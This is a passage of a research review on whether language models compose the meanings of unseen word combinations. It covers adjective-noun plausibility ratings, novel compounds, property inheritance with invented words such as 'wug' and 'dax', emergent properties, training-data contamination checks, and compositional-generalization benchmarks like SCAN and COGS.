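In *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) studied how BERT and similar models represent adjectives combined with nouns. A skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter are skilled in different ways, while a French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way. Knowing the noun as well as the adjective helped predict a model's final vector for "skilled", but the noun added little for "French". The pattern also held for invented nouns, which the researchers made by giving the models new vectors in place of words, so it can't come from stored phrases. However, the theory they were testing also predicts that "fake" changes the vector of the noun it modifies more than "French" does, and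 the models did not consistently show this.

### Ratings of 10,000 phrases

In the study that measured how few adjective-noun pairs English uses, Sathe and colleagues also tested about 10,000 phrases that an earlier project had selected because they were missing from a corpus. They asked 1,000 people to rate how much sense the phrases make on a scale from 1 to 7, with each person rating 200. Most phrases received low ratings, but a substantial number received high ones. "Amazing emperor" averaged 7.00 and "twin recycling" 2.87. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.99.

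They then compared the ratings with the predictions of language models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model a short prompt ending in the adjective and recorded the probability it gave the noun. No model's probabilities explained more than 10 percent of the variation in the ranking of the phrases, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The frequencies of the adjectives and nouns did no better.

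The two studies used different models, questions and scores, and any of these could explain the difference.

The largest model Sathe and colleagues tested was MPT-30B, from 2023. In the other study, the two smaller Llama 2 Chat models, also from 2023, had divergences of 0.30 and 0.38, about as poor as a uniform guess. Small models from that period failed both tests. Only models with about 70 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, got below 0.20, and nobody seems to have tested those on the 10,000 phrases.

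The two studies set different tasks. Ross and colleagues used only phrases that make sense and asked whether the noun still applies, and for half of the adjectives the answer is nearly always "Definitely yes". Sathe and colleagues asked about phrases that range from sensible to meaningless, so giving the same answer for every phrase would not have explained any of the differences between them. A model could correctly answer that a tiny scarf is a scarf and still be unable to tell that "amazing emperor" makes more sense than "yellow certainty".

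A word's probability depends on much more than whether the phrase makes sense. Thousands of nouns can follow "amazing", so even a sensible one may have a tiny probability. Common nouns also have an advantage. "Certainty" is about one and a half times as frequent as "emperor" in the corpus, so a model based only on word frequencies would give "yellow certainty" a higher score than "amazing emperor". Dividing by the noun's overall probability, as pointwise mutual information does, would remove this advantage, but Sathe and colleagues used the uncorrected probabilities. They acknowledge that the models may encode whether a phrase makes sense without this showing in the probabilities, though they consider it unlikely, and they suggest prompting as an alternative.

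Probability partly reflects plausibility when word pairs are common. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), Keller and Lapata found in 2003 that probabilities calculated from web counts correlated at 0.6 with people's plausibility judgements for frequent pairs.

Asking a model directly avoids some of these problems but creates others, such as scores that depend on the prompt. In the test with stories, Llama 2 70B scored 32 percent when the prompt contained five worked examples and 70 percent when it contained none, although its knowledge of fake concerts was the same in both cases. One of the examples was answered "Unsure", and after seeing them the model gave that answer to many questions, losing the point each time.

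Still, scoring can't be the whole explanation. *The Two Word Test* (2023) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard directly how meaningful 1,768 noun pairs are, from "baby boy" to "goat sky". All three did poorly compared with 150 human participants. Even when asked only whether a phrase made sense, GPT-3.5 and Bard consistently accepted nonsense. GPT-4 did much better on this simpler question, but significantly worse than people. This suggests that older models had a real weakness that better ones were starting to overcome. Scoring probably made the models tested by Sathe and colleagues look worse than they were, but measuring by how much would require testing the same models on both sets of phrases with the same kind of question.

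### GPT-3 and the chocolate crocodile

Noun compounds are harder to interpret than most adjective-noun phrases because they don't state how the two nouns relate. A chocolate bunny is chocolate in the shape of a bunny, but a chocolate factory is a factory that makes chocolate. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) tested how well GPT-3 could paraphrase such compounds. Human judges accepted 95.6 percent of its paraphrases of established compounds and 83.8 percent of those for 105 new or rare ones.

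For the new compounds, the judges accepted only 73.3 percent of the explanations people wrote. That doesn't necessarily mean GPT-3 understood the phrases better, because the human writers were online workers paid per task, who had little reason to spend time on a difficult phrase, and the judges rejected a number of reasonable human answers. The researchers also chose mainly compounds they could interpret themselves. Some of the 105 compounds occur in C4, so the test covers rare phrases as well as absent ones.

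GPT-3 once described a chocolate crocodile as a large, aggressive reptile from Africa, ignoring the word "chocolate". Coil and Shwartz searched the C4 corpus for short word sequences from GPT-3's explanations. For established compounds, correct explanations contained more sequences found in the corpus than incorrect ones did, but for new compounds, the incorrect explanations contained more. Reusing wording from the corpus helps when the corpus already contains an explanation of the phrase, but otherwise it is more likely to lead to an explanation of the noun alone.

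In a separate 2022 study, Li and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-3 follows the principles people use to interpret new compounds. For instance, GPT-3 defined a banana table as a banana, although the second noun in an English compound normally names the kind of thing. *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's definitions of new Greek words with those of Greek speakers. The definitions agreed significantly less for compounds than for words formed with prefixes and suffixes or by blending two words.

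### Newer models

No published test appears to cover the 798 phrases on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the 75 percent figure describes what models could do in 2024. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which might help with "homemade cat" in the same way the stories did.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), the closest recent study, uses three tests of adjective-noun inference on older models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. It does not check which phrases occur in the models' training text. In one test, the models had to judge whether a thing belongs to the category its name seems to contain. For example, a trench coat is a coat, but a turncoat is not. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 67 percent right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got only 46 percent.

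In another test, three models had the same score of 78.49, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. Yet simple classifiers could predict the right answers from the models' internal vectors better than chance. This is consistent with the idea that models may infer more than their answers show, but Dhar and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information.

Recent models readily produce rare combinations. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek to imitate entries to a contest for deliberately terrible opening sentences. The models' sentences contained more rare adjective-noun phrases than the human entries. However, writing an odd phrase is easier than judging what it means, because the humour depends partly on the words not fitting together.

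*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing understanding, using models that include GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B. In "I drank the bottle", a reader has to take "bottle" to mean its contents. The larger models recognised such shifts in meaning even when the sentence contained an invented word. They were much worse at learning what English speakers avoid. People say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same form, which even the largest models did not do.

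Bonial and colleagues attribute the contrast to the evidence available in text. A mismatch such as drinking a bottle is surprising, and the sentence itself suggests how to resolve it, but text contains no record of the combinations that speakers avoided. In Zhao's terms, the models failed to treat an absence as informative even where a learner should have expected to see the combination. The models may therefore be better at interpreting an unseen combination than at recognising that its absence has a reason.

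## Whether models know which properties a new or combined concept has

Anyone who reads that a dax is a kind of gorilla can conclude that a dax has hair, even if they have never seen the word before. Psychologists call this property inheritance. Researchers can use invented words to test a trained model for it without searching the training text, because that text contains no properties of those words for the model to recall. Other tests combine two familiar concepts, such as "peeled" and "apple", and the model has to work out which properties disappear, appear or stay. A peeled apple is white instead of red, but still edible.

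Both kinds of test put some of the necessary information in the prompt, whereas Sobotka and colleagues mainly studied how a property spreads through the knowledge stored in a model's weights.

### Inheritance with a distractor

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) uses minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "a robin" than after "a penguin", so the result doesn't depend on how common "can fly" is.

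The collection has 49,280 such pairs, covering 521 everyday things and 3,645 properties. The 22 models tested, which had up to 6 billion parameters in the main experiment, chose correctly in 68.4 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did much better when the wrong answer was picked at random than when it resembled the right one. For a zebra's stripes, for example, the similar alternatives were a horse, a deer and a giraffe.

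The researchers then added an invented animal, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Average accuracy was 68.9 percent, slightly higher than the 67.1 percent for the same animals in plain sentences. A model could succeed without inferring that the wug inherits the robin's properties, because "robin" and "fly" often occur together. The models were also right about the wug in 41.3 percent of the cases where they had been wrong about the real animal, and inherited knowledge can't explain those correct answers.

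To rule out word association, Misra and colleagues added a distractor, a sentence about a second invented animal. The text now says that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. One version ends with the conclusion that the wug can fly, and the other with the conclusion that the dax can. Both versions mention robins and penguins, so the model has to keep track of which animal is which. The distractor came either before the sentence about the wug or between it and the conclusion. The first three rows below show what simple strategies would score.

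| | Distractor first | Distractor in between |
|---|---|---|
| Word association only | 50% | 50% |
| Always choosing the animal named last | 100% | 0% |
| Correct inheritance | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the 22 models | 59.2% | 47.2% |

The average over both orders is 53.2 percent, barely better than guessing. Among models that predict the next word, larger ones did worse when the distractor came in between. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, chose correctly for only 23.8 percent of the pairs it had got right in plain sentences. A score that far below 50 percent means that it consistently preferred the wrong animal, which was the one named last. GPT-3 also scored below chance on a small sample of these questions.

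"Wug" is a familiar word in linguistics and usually refers to a birdlike creature, so the models might have had expectations about it. But when Misra and colleagues replaced the invented words with random new ones, the models made the same choice 80 percent of the time and the overall results were similar.

### Whether examples in the prompt help

These models received no instructions or examples, whereas people in psychology experiments normally get both. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, therefore repeated the hardest part of the test with up to six worked examples in the prompt, with and without instructions. They tested 12 models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

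If the first animal is the right one in every example, though, a model could learn to choose the first animal without considering beavers or flat tails. To test for this, the researchers wrote some prompts in which the right animal always came first in the examples and others in which it always came last. They then tested each model in both orders, using new questions that shared no animals, properties or invented words with the examples. A model that had learned the position would do well in only one order, while a model that used the meaning would do well in both.

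Without examples, the models that had no instruction tuning were at chance on average. With more examples, their accuracy rose to about the level of their knowledge of the real animals. But many of the same models failed when the researchers instead asked "Which one of them has a flat tail?" The models now had to choose between "wug" and "dax", so they could answer using only a rule about position. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B often chose the word in the position where the examples had the correct answer, and sometimes scored below chance when that position was misleading. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B stayed above chance.

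The four instruction-tuned models scored above chance on both versions, but position affected them too. The tuned OLMo 7B preferred the animal named first even when the correct answer in every example was the animal named last. How much examples help therefore depends on the form of the question, and testing only one order of the animals could give very misleading results.

Researchers still use COMPS to test models trained on limited text, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes. Small models can improve on the easy version without improving much on the hard one. In *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), initializing a small model with word vectors based on visual information raised its average accuracy for invented animals by 3.65 points when there was no distractor, but by at most 0.15 points when there was one. Better associations between words could explain this pattern.

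### Category membership or similarity

A model that passes these tests could be using an entity's category or its resemblance to other entities. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two by inventing the property instead of the animal. For example, they told the model that dogs are daxable and asked whether corgis are too. The model has to know already that corgis are dogs.

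If only category membership matters, a property of dogs should extend to every dog and to nothing else. If similarity matters, the property should extend more readily to typical dogs than to unusual ones, and also to some things that aren't dogs. People show at least the preference for typical members. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that they extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

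The researchers collected 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half were as dissimilar as possible. They measured similarity in two ways, with vectors for word senses and with vectors fitted to people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. On the second measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

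Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered according to membership in 79 to 90 percent of cases. They usually extended the property even to members with low similarity and withheld it from similar non-members. However, they were more likely to say yes when similarity was higher. The correlation between similarity and the probability of "Yes" was between 0.26 and 0.42 for the word-sense vectors and between 0.59 and 0.68 for the vectors based on human judgements. Part of this correlation presumably comes from membership, because members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. The difference in answers between similar and dissimilar members is better evidence that similarity has a separate effect.

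Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out how the models reach these answers. This method searches for a part of a model's internal vector that carries a particular piece of information, here whether the second thing is a kind of the first. That part may not match individual entries of the vector, so the method learns a rotation that re-expresses the vector along new axes. It then replaces the values on some of these axes with values from another question.

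Suppose the model is told that birds are daxable and asked whether orchids are. It should answer no. The researchers then replace the chosen values with those from the same question about robins. If these values encode category membership, the answer should change to yes. The score is the proportion of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the inserted membership implies.

The best swaps, usually in the middle layers and at the last token of the second noun, worked in 80 to 90 percent of cases. As a check, the researchers trained the method to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no, and the method always did worse at this. The successful swaps therefore reflect something about the model and not just the method's flexibility.

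They then tested the same swaps only on dissimilar members and similar non-members, where membership and similarity predict different answers. When similarity was based on human judgements, the success rate fell from 80–85 percent to 63–67 percent. When it was based on word senses, the rate fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models' vectors.

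The size of this drop is hard to interpret because the initial success rates were within about four points of the models' own accuracy on the same kind of question. If a model already treats a bee as a bird, inserting its values for bees and birds will give the wrong answer even if the method has located them precisely. The result does show that similarity affects the judgement of membership itself, so the model does not first look up the category and then adjust its answer for similarity.

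In this report's terms, the models mostly used composition through the category, with some influence from analogy. Sloman tested people only on members of the category, so we don't know whether they make the same mistakes with bees.

### Properties that appear, stay or disappear

The properties of a combined concept don't always come from its parts. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of property. A component property belongs to one of the parts and stays in the combination (a green apple is still good for health). An emergent property belongs to the combination but to neither part (an apple on a toothpick is unstable). A cancelled property belongs to a part but not to the combination (a rotten apple is not crisp).

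Their collection has 12,315 items, each pairing a phrase with a property labelled as component (8,201 items), emergent (2,501) or cancelled (1,613). In the first two tasks, models had to name an emergent or cancelled property of a given phrase. In the third, they received a noun and a property and had to add a modifier that makes the property emerge. For "apple" and "rare", "blue apple" is a good answer because blue apples are rare, while apples and blue things in general are not.

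GPT-4o rated how strongly each concept has the property, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* is this rating, the emergence score is

*E* = max(*R*(phrase) − max(*R*(noun), *R*(modifier)), 0)

If "unstable" is rated 0.9 for an apple on a toothpick, 0.1 for an apple and 0.2 for a toothpick, its score is 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7. "Delicious" would score 0 if the apple alone were at least as delicious. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.85 with people's on a sample of 300 ratings. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for models used without special prompting methods.

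| | Emergent property | Cancelled property | Phrase for an emergent property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the collection | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

All the models did worse on emergent properties than on cancelled ones. When they made mistakes, they usually named a property that fits the phrase but already belongs to one of its parts. The comparison with people is rough, because only five students took part and the researchers used the best result when several students had completed the same test.

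When GPT-4o repeatedly listed related concepts and discarded irrelevant ones before answering, its three scores rose by about 3 to 5 points. This suggests that the model had relevant knowledge it did not use when it answered immediately. Taking the related concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, raised the scores by 5 to 8 points.

In a fourth task, GPT-4o had to classify properties as emergent, component, cancelled or unrelated. It averaged 57.5 percent accuracy on the first three types, compared with 81 percent for people, and 56.4 percent across all four. It recognised 90 percent of the emergent properties but also called 60 percent of the component properties emergent. Its accuracy rose to 82.6 percent when it only had to decide whether the phrase has the property, so its main difficulty was identifying where a property comes from.

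Whether a property is emergent isn't always clear. An apple's flesh is white before anyone peels it, so whether whiteness is an emergent property of a peeled apple depends on whether "apple" brings to mind the skin or the whole fruit. When Song and colleagues had new annotators check samples of the final labels, agreement was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Models may also be recalling the properties. The researchers found the phrases by searching books, Wikipedia and other public text for comparisons such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick", so many of the properties came from sentences that state or imply them, and a model may have read those sentences. The phrases are unusual, but that doesn't mean a model has never seen them. Their average pointwise mutual information is −1.03 on a logarithmic scale, which means that their words occur together about half as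 often as chance predicts. The calculation leaves out phrases with no occurrences.

Whether a property applies can also depend on the category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Dhar and colleagues tested 12 models on such inferences, and their scores ranged from 33.3 to 42.7. Five scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if half the correct answers were yes. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 14 billion parameters, and the result may reflect how the questions were asked as much as what the models know.

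### Blends of unrelated things

In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a harder version of the task, in which they had to blend two randomly chosen things into a new concept. The results now include models from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, one model invented a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals and, as one of its emergent properties, evolves its own exchange protocols.

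A valid blend requires an abstract description that fits both things. On average, the 35 models found one in 43.4 percent of cases, and the most successful, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 64.8 percent. In one failure, Fable 5.1 described both photosynthesis and bread as a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true only of bread. But when models found a valid description, they produced a coherent concept 97.1 percent of the time.

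People found a valid description in only 12.8 percent of cases, but skipped questions counted as failures. Three language models also judged the answers, and even when all three agreed, they matched human judgements only 75 percent of the time. Because the pairs are random, models are much less likely to be recalling answers than with phrases taken from books. But a blend only has to be coherent, and a model can choose whichever emergent properties are easiest to justify, which is easier than knowing what an actual combination is like.

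### Composition from facts in the prompt

Sometimes a text attributes a property to an entity without using the property word to modify the entity word. In "the blue color of this hat", "blue" modifies "color", so a reader has to infer that if the hat's color is blue, the hat is blue.

*Do Neural Language Models Inferentially Compose Concepts the Way Humans Can?* (Rodriguez, Wang and Pylkkänen, 2024) tested this with people and eight language models. It measured how strongly people and models expected "hat" to follow "This blue" after a context that either introduced the combination directly or left it to be inferred. RoBERTa, BERT-large and GPT-2 came closest to the human responses, while the other models had difficulty identifying the combinations. Those three models date from 2018 or 2019, so resembling people on this test evidently does not require a recent model. Any earlier mention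 of a hat can also make "hat" more likely, whatever the hat's colour, which complicates the test.

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested composition with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt lists who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people, followed by an example solved step by step and a question such as who Amber's parent's friend is. The model names the person in one task and, in the other, writes the formula friend(parent(amber)), which describes how to find the person. Half of the questions use arbitrary symbols instead of names and relations, so a model can't rely on having seen similar exercises.

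Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, named the right person in 79.8 percent of cases and wrote the right formula in 95.0 percent. The 32 human participants, who saw only phrases with two relations, were better at naming the person (82.8 percent) than at writing the formula (71.1 percent). The breakdown of the models' results below includes one reported figure, 66.1 percent, and three derived from the reported averages.

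| | Ordinary words | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Write the formula | 96.7% | 93.3% |

With ordinary words, the gap between the tasks was only about 3 points. The models' weakness at naming the person therefore comes mainly from the questions with symbols, where they must translate the names as well as follow the relations. Accuracy across all tasks fell from 93.0 percent for two relations to 82.4 percent for five. The gap between the tasks grew with the number of relations for standard models but stayed fairly stable for models trained to reason before answering.

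These results are good evidence of composition, because the answer to a question about arbitrary symbols can't come from a stored pairing. But they show composition of facts that the model has just read. The tests differ in how much they leave for the model to supply from its training:

| Test | Given in the prompt | Needed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | a dax is a gorilla | what gorillas are like |
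| Invented property | dogs are daxable | corgis are dogs |
| Combined concept | "peeled apple" | what apples and peeling are like |
| Personal relations | everyone's relations | how to read the phrase |

To infer that trout have gills from training text that never pairs the two, a model may need to retrieve from its weights both that trout are fish and that fish have gills. A prompt that begins "A dax is a fish" supplies the category, so the model only has to retrieve the fact that fish have gills. The question about corgis supplies the property, so the model only has to retrieve the category. A model could pass both tests and still fail to retrieve and combine the two facts by itself, as models that had learned both facts often did on the two-step questions of Zhang and colleagues.

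Failing these tests doesn't directly show that a model would fail with familiar concepts either. A model that confuses the wug with the dax has lost track of two names introduced a sentence earlier. It may still infer that trout have gills, because "trout" is a familiar word whose meaning it doesn't have to work out from the prompt.

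## Test designs that separate composition from memory and similarity

A correct answer about an unseen combination is evidence of composition only if the model could not have reached it by recall, analogy or guessing. Wrong answers need the same scrutiny, because the training text may not determine the correct answer.

### Searching the training text

People can't reliably guess what training text contains. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues searched the 7.7 billion words that GPT-2 learned from and found forms like "becomed" and "teached" for all 92 basic irregular verbs of English. Some studies of language acquisition assume that children never hear such forms and infer that a child who says them must be applying a rule.

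The search also has to cover the model's own training text. Ross and colleagues had to use C4 as a stand-in. Suppose a phrase occurs ten times in a training text 50 times the size of C4. If C4 is like a random sample of that text, the phrase would appear in it 0.2 times on average, and the chance of it not appearing at all would be 82 percent. Ross and colleagues could at least rule out that the models had memorised the human ratings, because the developers trained the models before the ratings were published.

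Tools that look for leaked test questions can't establish that a combination is unseen. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes exact search over internet-scale text, takes every 50-character stretch of a question that begins at the start of a word and calculates the share that occurs in the corpus. A question counts as clean below 20 percent and as dirty from 80 percent. But "Does a trout have gills?" has only 24 characters, too few for one such stretch, and a longer version could count as clean even if hundreds of sentences in the corpus state that trout have gills. To check whether a combination is unseen, one has to search the corpus for the entity and the property near each other.

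Exact search also misses paraphrases and translations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, acknowledges this limitation in its filter, which looks for matching sequences of eight tokens. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of Olmo 3's training text for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76 percent of the problems in another. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5 percent of these passages.

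In one experiment, researchers trained a model on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Training on passages that were merely similar to the questions had almost no effect. A model can therefore improve on unseen questions because it has learned the peculiarities of one test. Checking whether accuracy also rises on a related test can reveal this. Here it did not rise, but the model was near chance on the related test to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence.

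Translated test items are even harder to find in training data. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained models on translated test sets, which raised their scores on the originals without leaving any overlap to detect. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tried two methods of detecting memorised text from a model's behaviour. Most of the signal disappeared when models were trained on Arabic translations.

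A search by meaning works better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared embeddings of training samples and test questions, then used a language model to judge whether each sample leaked the question. In two checks, the model identified 87.5 and 79.1 percent of the contaminated samples and flagged only one uncontaminated sample in total. One could search for "trout have gills" in the same way, but a model that misses up to about a fifth of the matches can't establish that a pairing is absent from the training data.

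### Invented words

Invented entities avoid most of these problems, but their names still need to be checked against the training text. To get entities that a model had never read about, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, had a Gemma model invent names that matched the background of real ones, such as an Australian-sounding name to replace an Australian cyclist's. They tested Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public corpus, so they could count how often the names appeared in the training text. For each type of fact, they sampled 1,000 names, half real and half invented. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented ones.

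A median of 2 means that at least half of the invented names in that group appeared in the Pile at least twice. The researchers checked only a sample because they had generated too many names to search for all of them. A few real names do little harm when the aim is to compare familiar and unfamiliar entities in general, but a test of unseen combinations should discard every name that appears in the Pile. An Australian-sounding name is also a clue to its owner's birthplace.

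The benchmark *COGS* (2020) trains models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, using real words rather than invented ones. Some nouns occur in only one kind of position in training, for example "hedgehog" as a subject, and the test uses them in another, as in "Emma liked the hedgehog". This combination is new to a model trained only on COGS, but a model pretrained on web text has probably read many sentences about people seeing and liking hedgehogs.

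In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced these nouns with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in C4, the text used to train the model T5. T5's accuracy fell from 83 percent to between 64 and 69 percent with these strings, and to between 6 and 32 percent with new tokens that had untrained vectors. They concluded that earlier exposure to the words inflates the scores of pretrained models. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed that replacing the words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch.

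However, their own control experiment complicates this conclusion. They also tested the replaced nouns in new sentences that used them in the position familiar from training:

| | Familiar position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Original nouns | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens | 38–79% | 7–37% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in the new position than in the familiar one, so its lower score could come entirely from difficulty with strange words. With new tokens, the new position was much harder, but pretraining seems to have caused some of that difficulty. A smaller T5 model got 75 percent right with new tokens without pretraining, and only 28 percent with full pretraining. A test with invented words should always include the same words in familiar combinations, because we learn little about composition if a model fails on both.

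### Hold-outs that are too easy or impossible

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what is in its training data, but they can still choose the wrong combinations to withhold. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" that a model has to turn into sequences of actions. In the best-known test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own. Recurrent networks got 99.8 percent of commands right when the withheld commands were chosen at random, but almost none when the commands combined "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice".

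Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, withheld combinations of words that the network had practised thoroughly:

| Withheld commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| "around right" after any verb | 2.5% |
| "opposite right" after any verb | 47.6% |
| "right" directly after any verb | 23.5% |

The training data in both of the first two rows leaves out "jump around right". In the first row, training includes "walk around right", so the network only needs to swap the verb. In the second, it has to combine what it learned about "around" from commands like "jump around left" with what it learned about "right". Adding commands with "around right" after just one other verb was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on "jump around right". The 98.4 percent accuracy is therefore evidence of analogy, and most random hold-outs allow the same shortcut.

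The failure with "jump" depended on the training data. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, noted that SCAN uses only three other verbs of this type. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" without enlarging the training set, and still showed "jump" only on its own. As they added verbs, ordinary transformers and recurrent networks improved until they were nearly perfect. The models' vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which suggests that three examples had been too few for the models to treat verbs as a class.

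The added verbs helped much less when some appeared in far more commands than others. The models performed poorly when a tenth of the verbs had 500 commands each and most had only one. Word use in natural text is also uneven, so success on a balanced artificial language may not carry over.

Other hold-outs can't be solved because the training data don't determine the answer. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compared two tests from COGS. In the first, the name Paula occurs only on its own in training, and the test uses it as a subject or object. Transformers trained from scratch got between 92 and 98 percent right. In the second, phrases like "on the table" follow only objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The test puts them after subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", and accuracy was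 0 or 1 percent.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the second test is unfair, because the training data are equally consistent with a rule that such phrases never follow subjects. They supported this by changing the training data. Accuracy on Paula as a subject fell from 92 to 3 percent when they gave Paula a formula that looked like a verb's, and to 22 percent when they removed all names from the subject position. When they let phrases with "beside" follow subjects in training, accuracy on the "impossible" test rose from 4 to 87 percent.

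Kim and Smolensky found in 2024 that people do generalise in a similar situation. Adults who learned an artificial language with modifiers in only one position tended to use them in other positions too. Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already knew a language, so the fair comparison is with a pretrained model. One such model, T5, got 76 percent right on the subject phrases after the usual COGS training. They consider this test legitimate because T5 had never seen COGS formulas before that training. The argument doesn't extend to tests of next-word prediction, because the model might have seen the combination in its pretraining text.

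Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) showed in *ReCOGS* that notational details of the COGS formulas that have nothing to do with meaning strongly affected the scores.

### Combinations that are new only in form

A combination may require nothing new from a model even if none of the wordings searched for appear in its training data. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied models that apply several functions in a row to a string of letters. Sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking the most frequent one and then sorting, so a model trained on one order can answer the other without combining anything.

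They call this composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions *F* and *F*′ are equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if

*F*(*x*) = *F*′(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

The degree of sharing between training and test is the proportion of test sequences that are equivalent to at least one training sequence.

The cleanest test used six random ciphers, each of which replaces every letter with a different one. Applying them in a different order gives a different overall cipher, so no two sequences are equivalent. The models learned the training sequences perfectly, but those trained only on final outputs got none of the withheld sequences right, whether these had two ciphers or six. Models trained to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect. When the researchers added a step that does nothing, the final-output models also became nearly perfect, because some sequences were now equivalent,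 such as "A, nothing, B" and "nothing, A, B".

The zero is more informative than Chang and colleagues' chance-level result on missing entries of a random table, because no learner could have inferred those entries, whereas here the training data usually determine the answer. To find the effect of cipher A followed by B, one can apply "A then D", undo "C then D" and apply "C then B". The steps involving C and D cancel, leaving A followed by B. The models did not learn to do this calculation, which is the same kind used to fill an empty cell from three others in a table generated by independent attributes.

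With ordinary string functions, such as sorting or extracting vowels, many sequences give the same output for only some inputs. The researchers linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least a certain share of 1,000 random strings, and put all sequences connected by a chain of links into one class. The table shows the accuracy of final-output models when none of the test sequences shared a class with a training sequence and when all of them did.

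| Share of outputs that must match | No shared classes | All classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A strict criterion misses partial matches, so they stay in the training data and the resulting 84 percent accuracy looks like composition. Under the loosest criterion, accuracy is almost zero without shared classes. But the classes also differ in which functions tend to come last, so withholding a whole class probably withholds some familiar endings too, a problem the cipher experiment doesn't have.

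Endings matter because of module coverage, the extent to which training uses each function in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as the test does. Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between test and training, averaged over the *k* positions:

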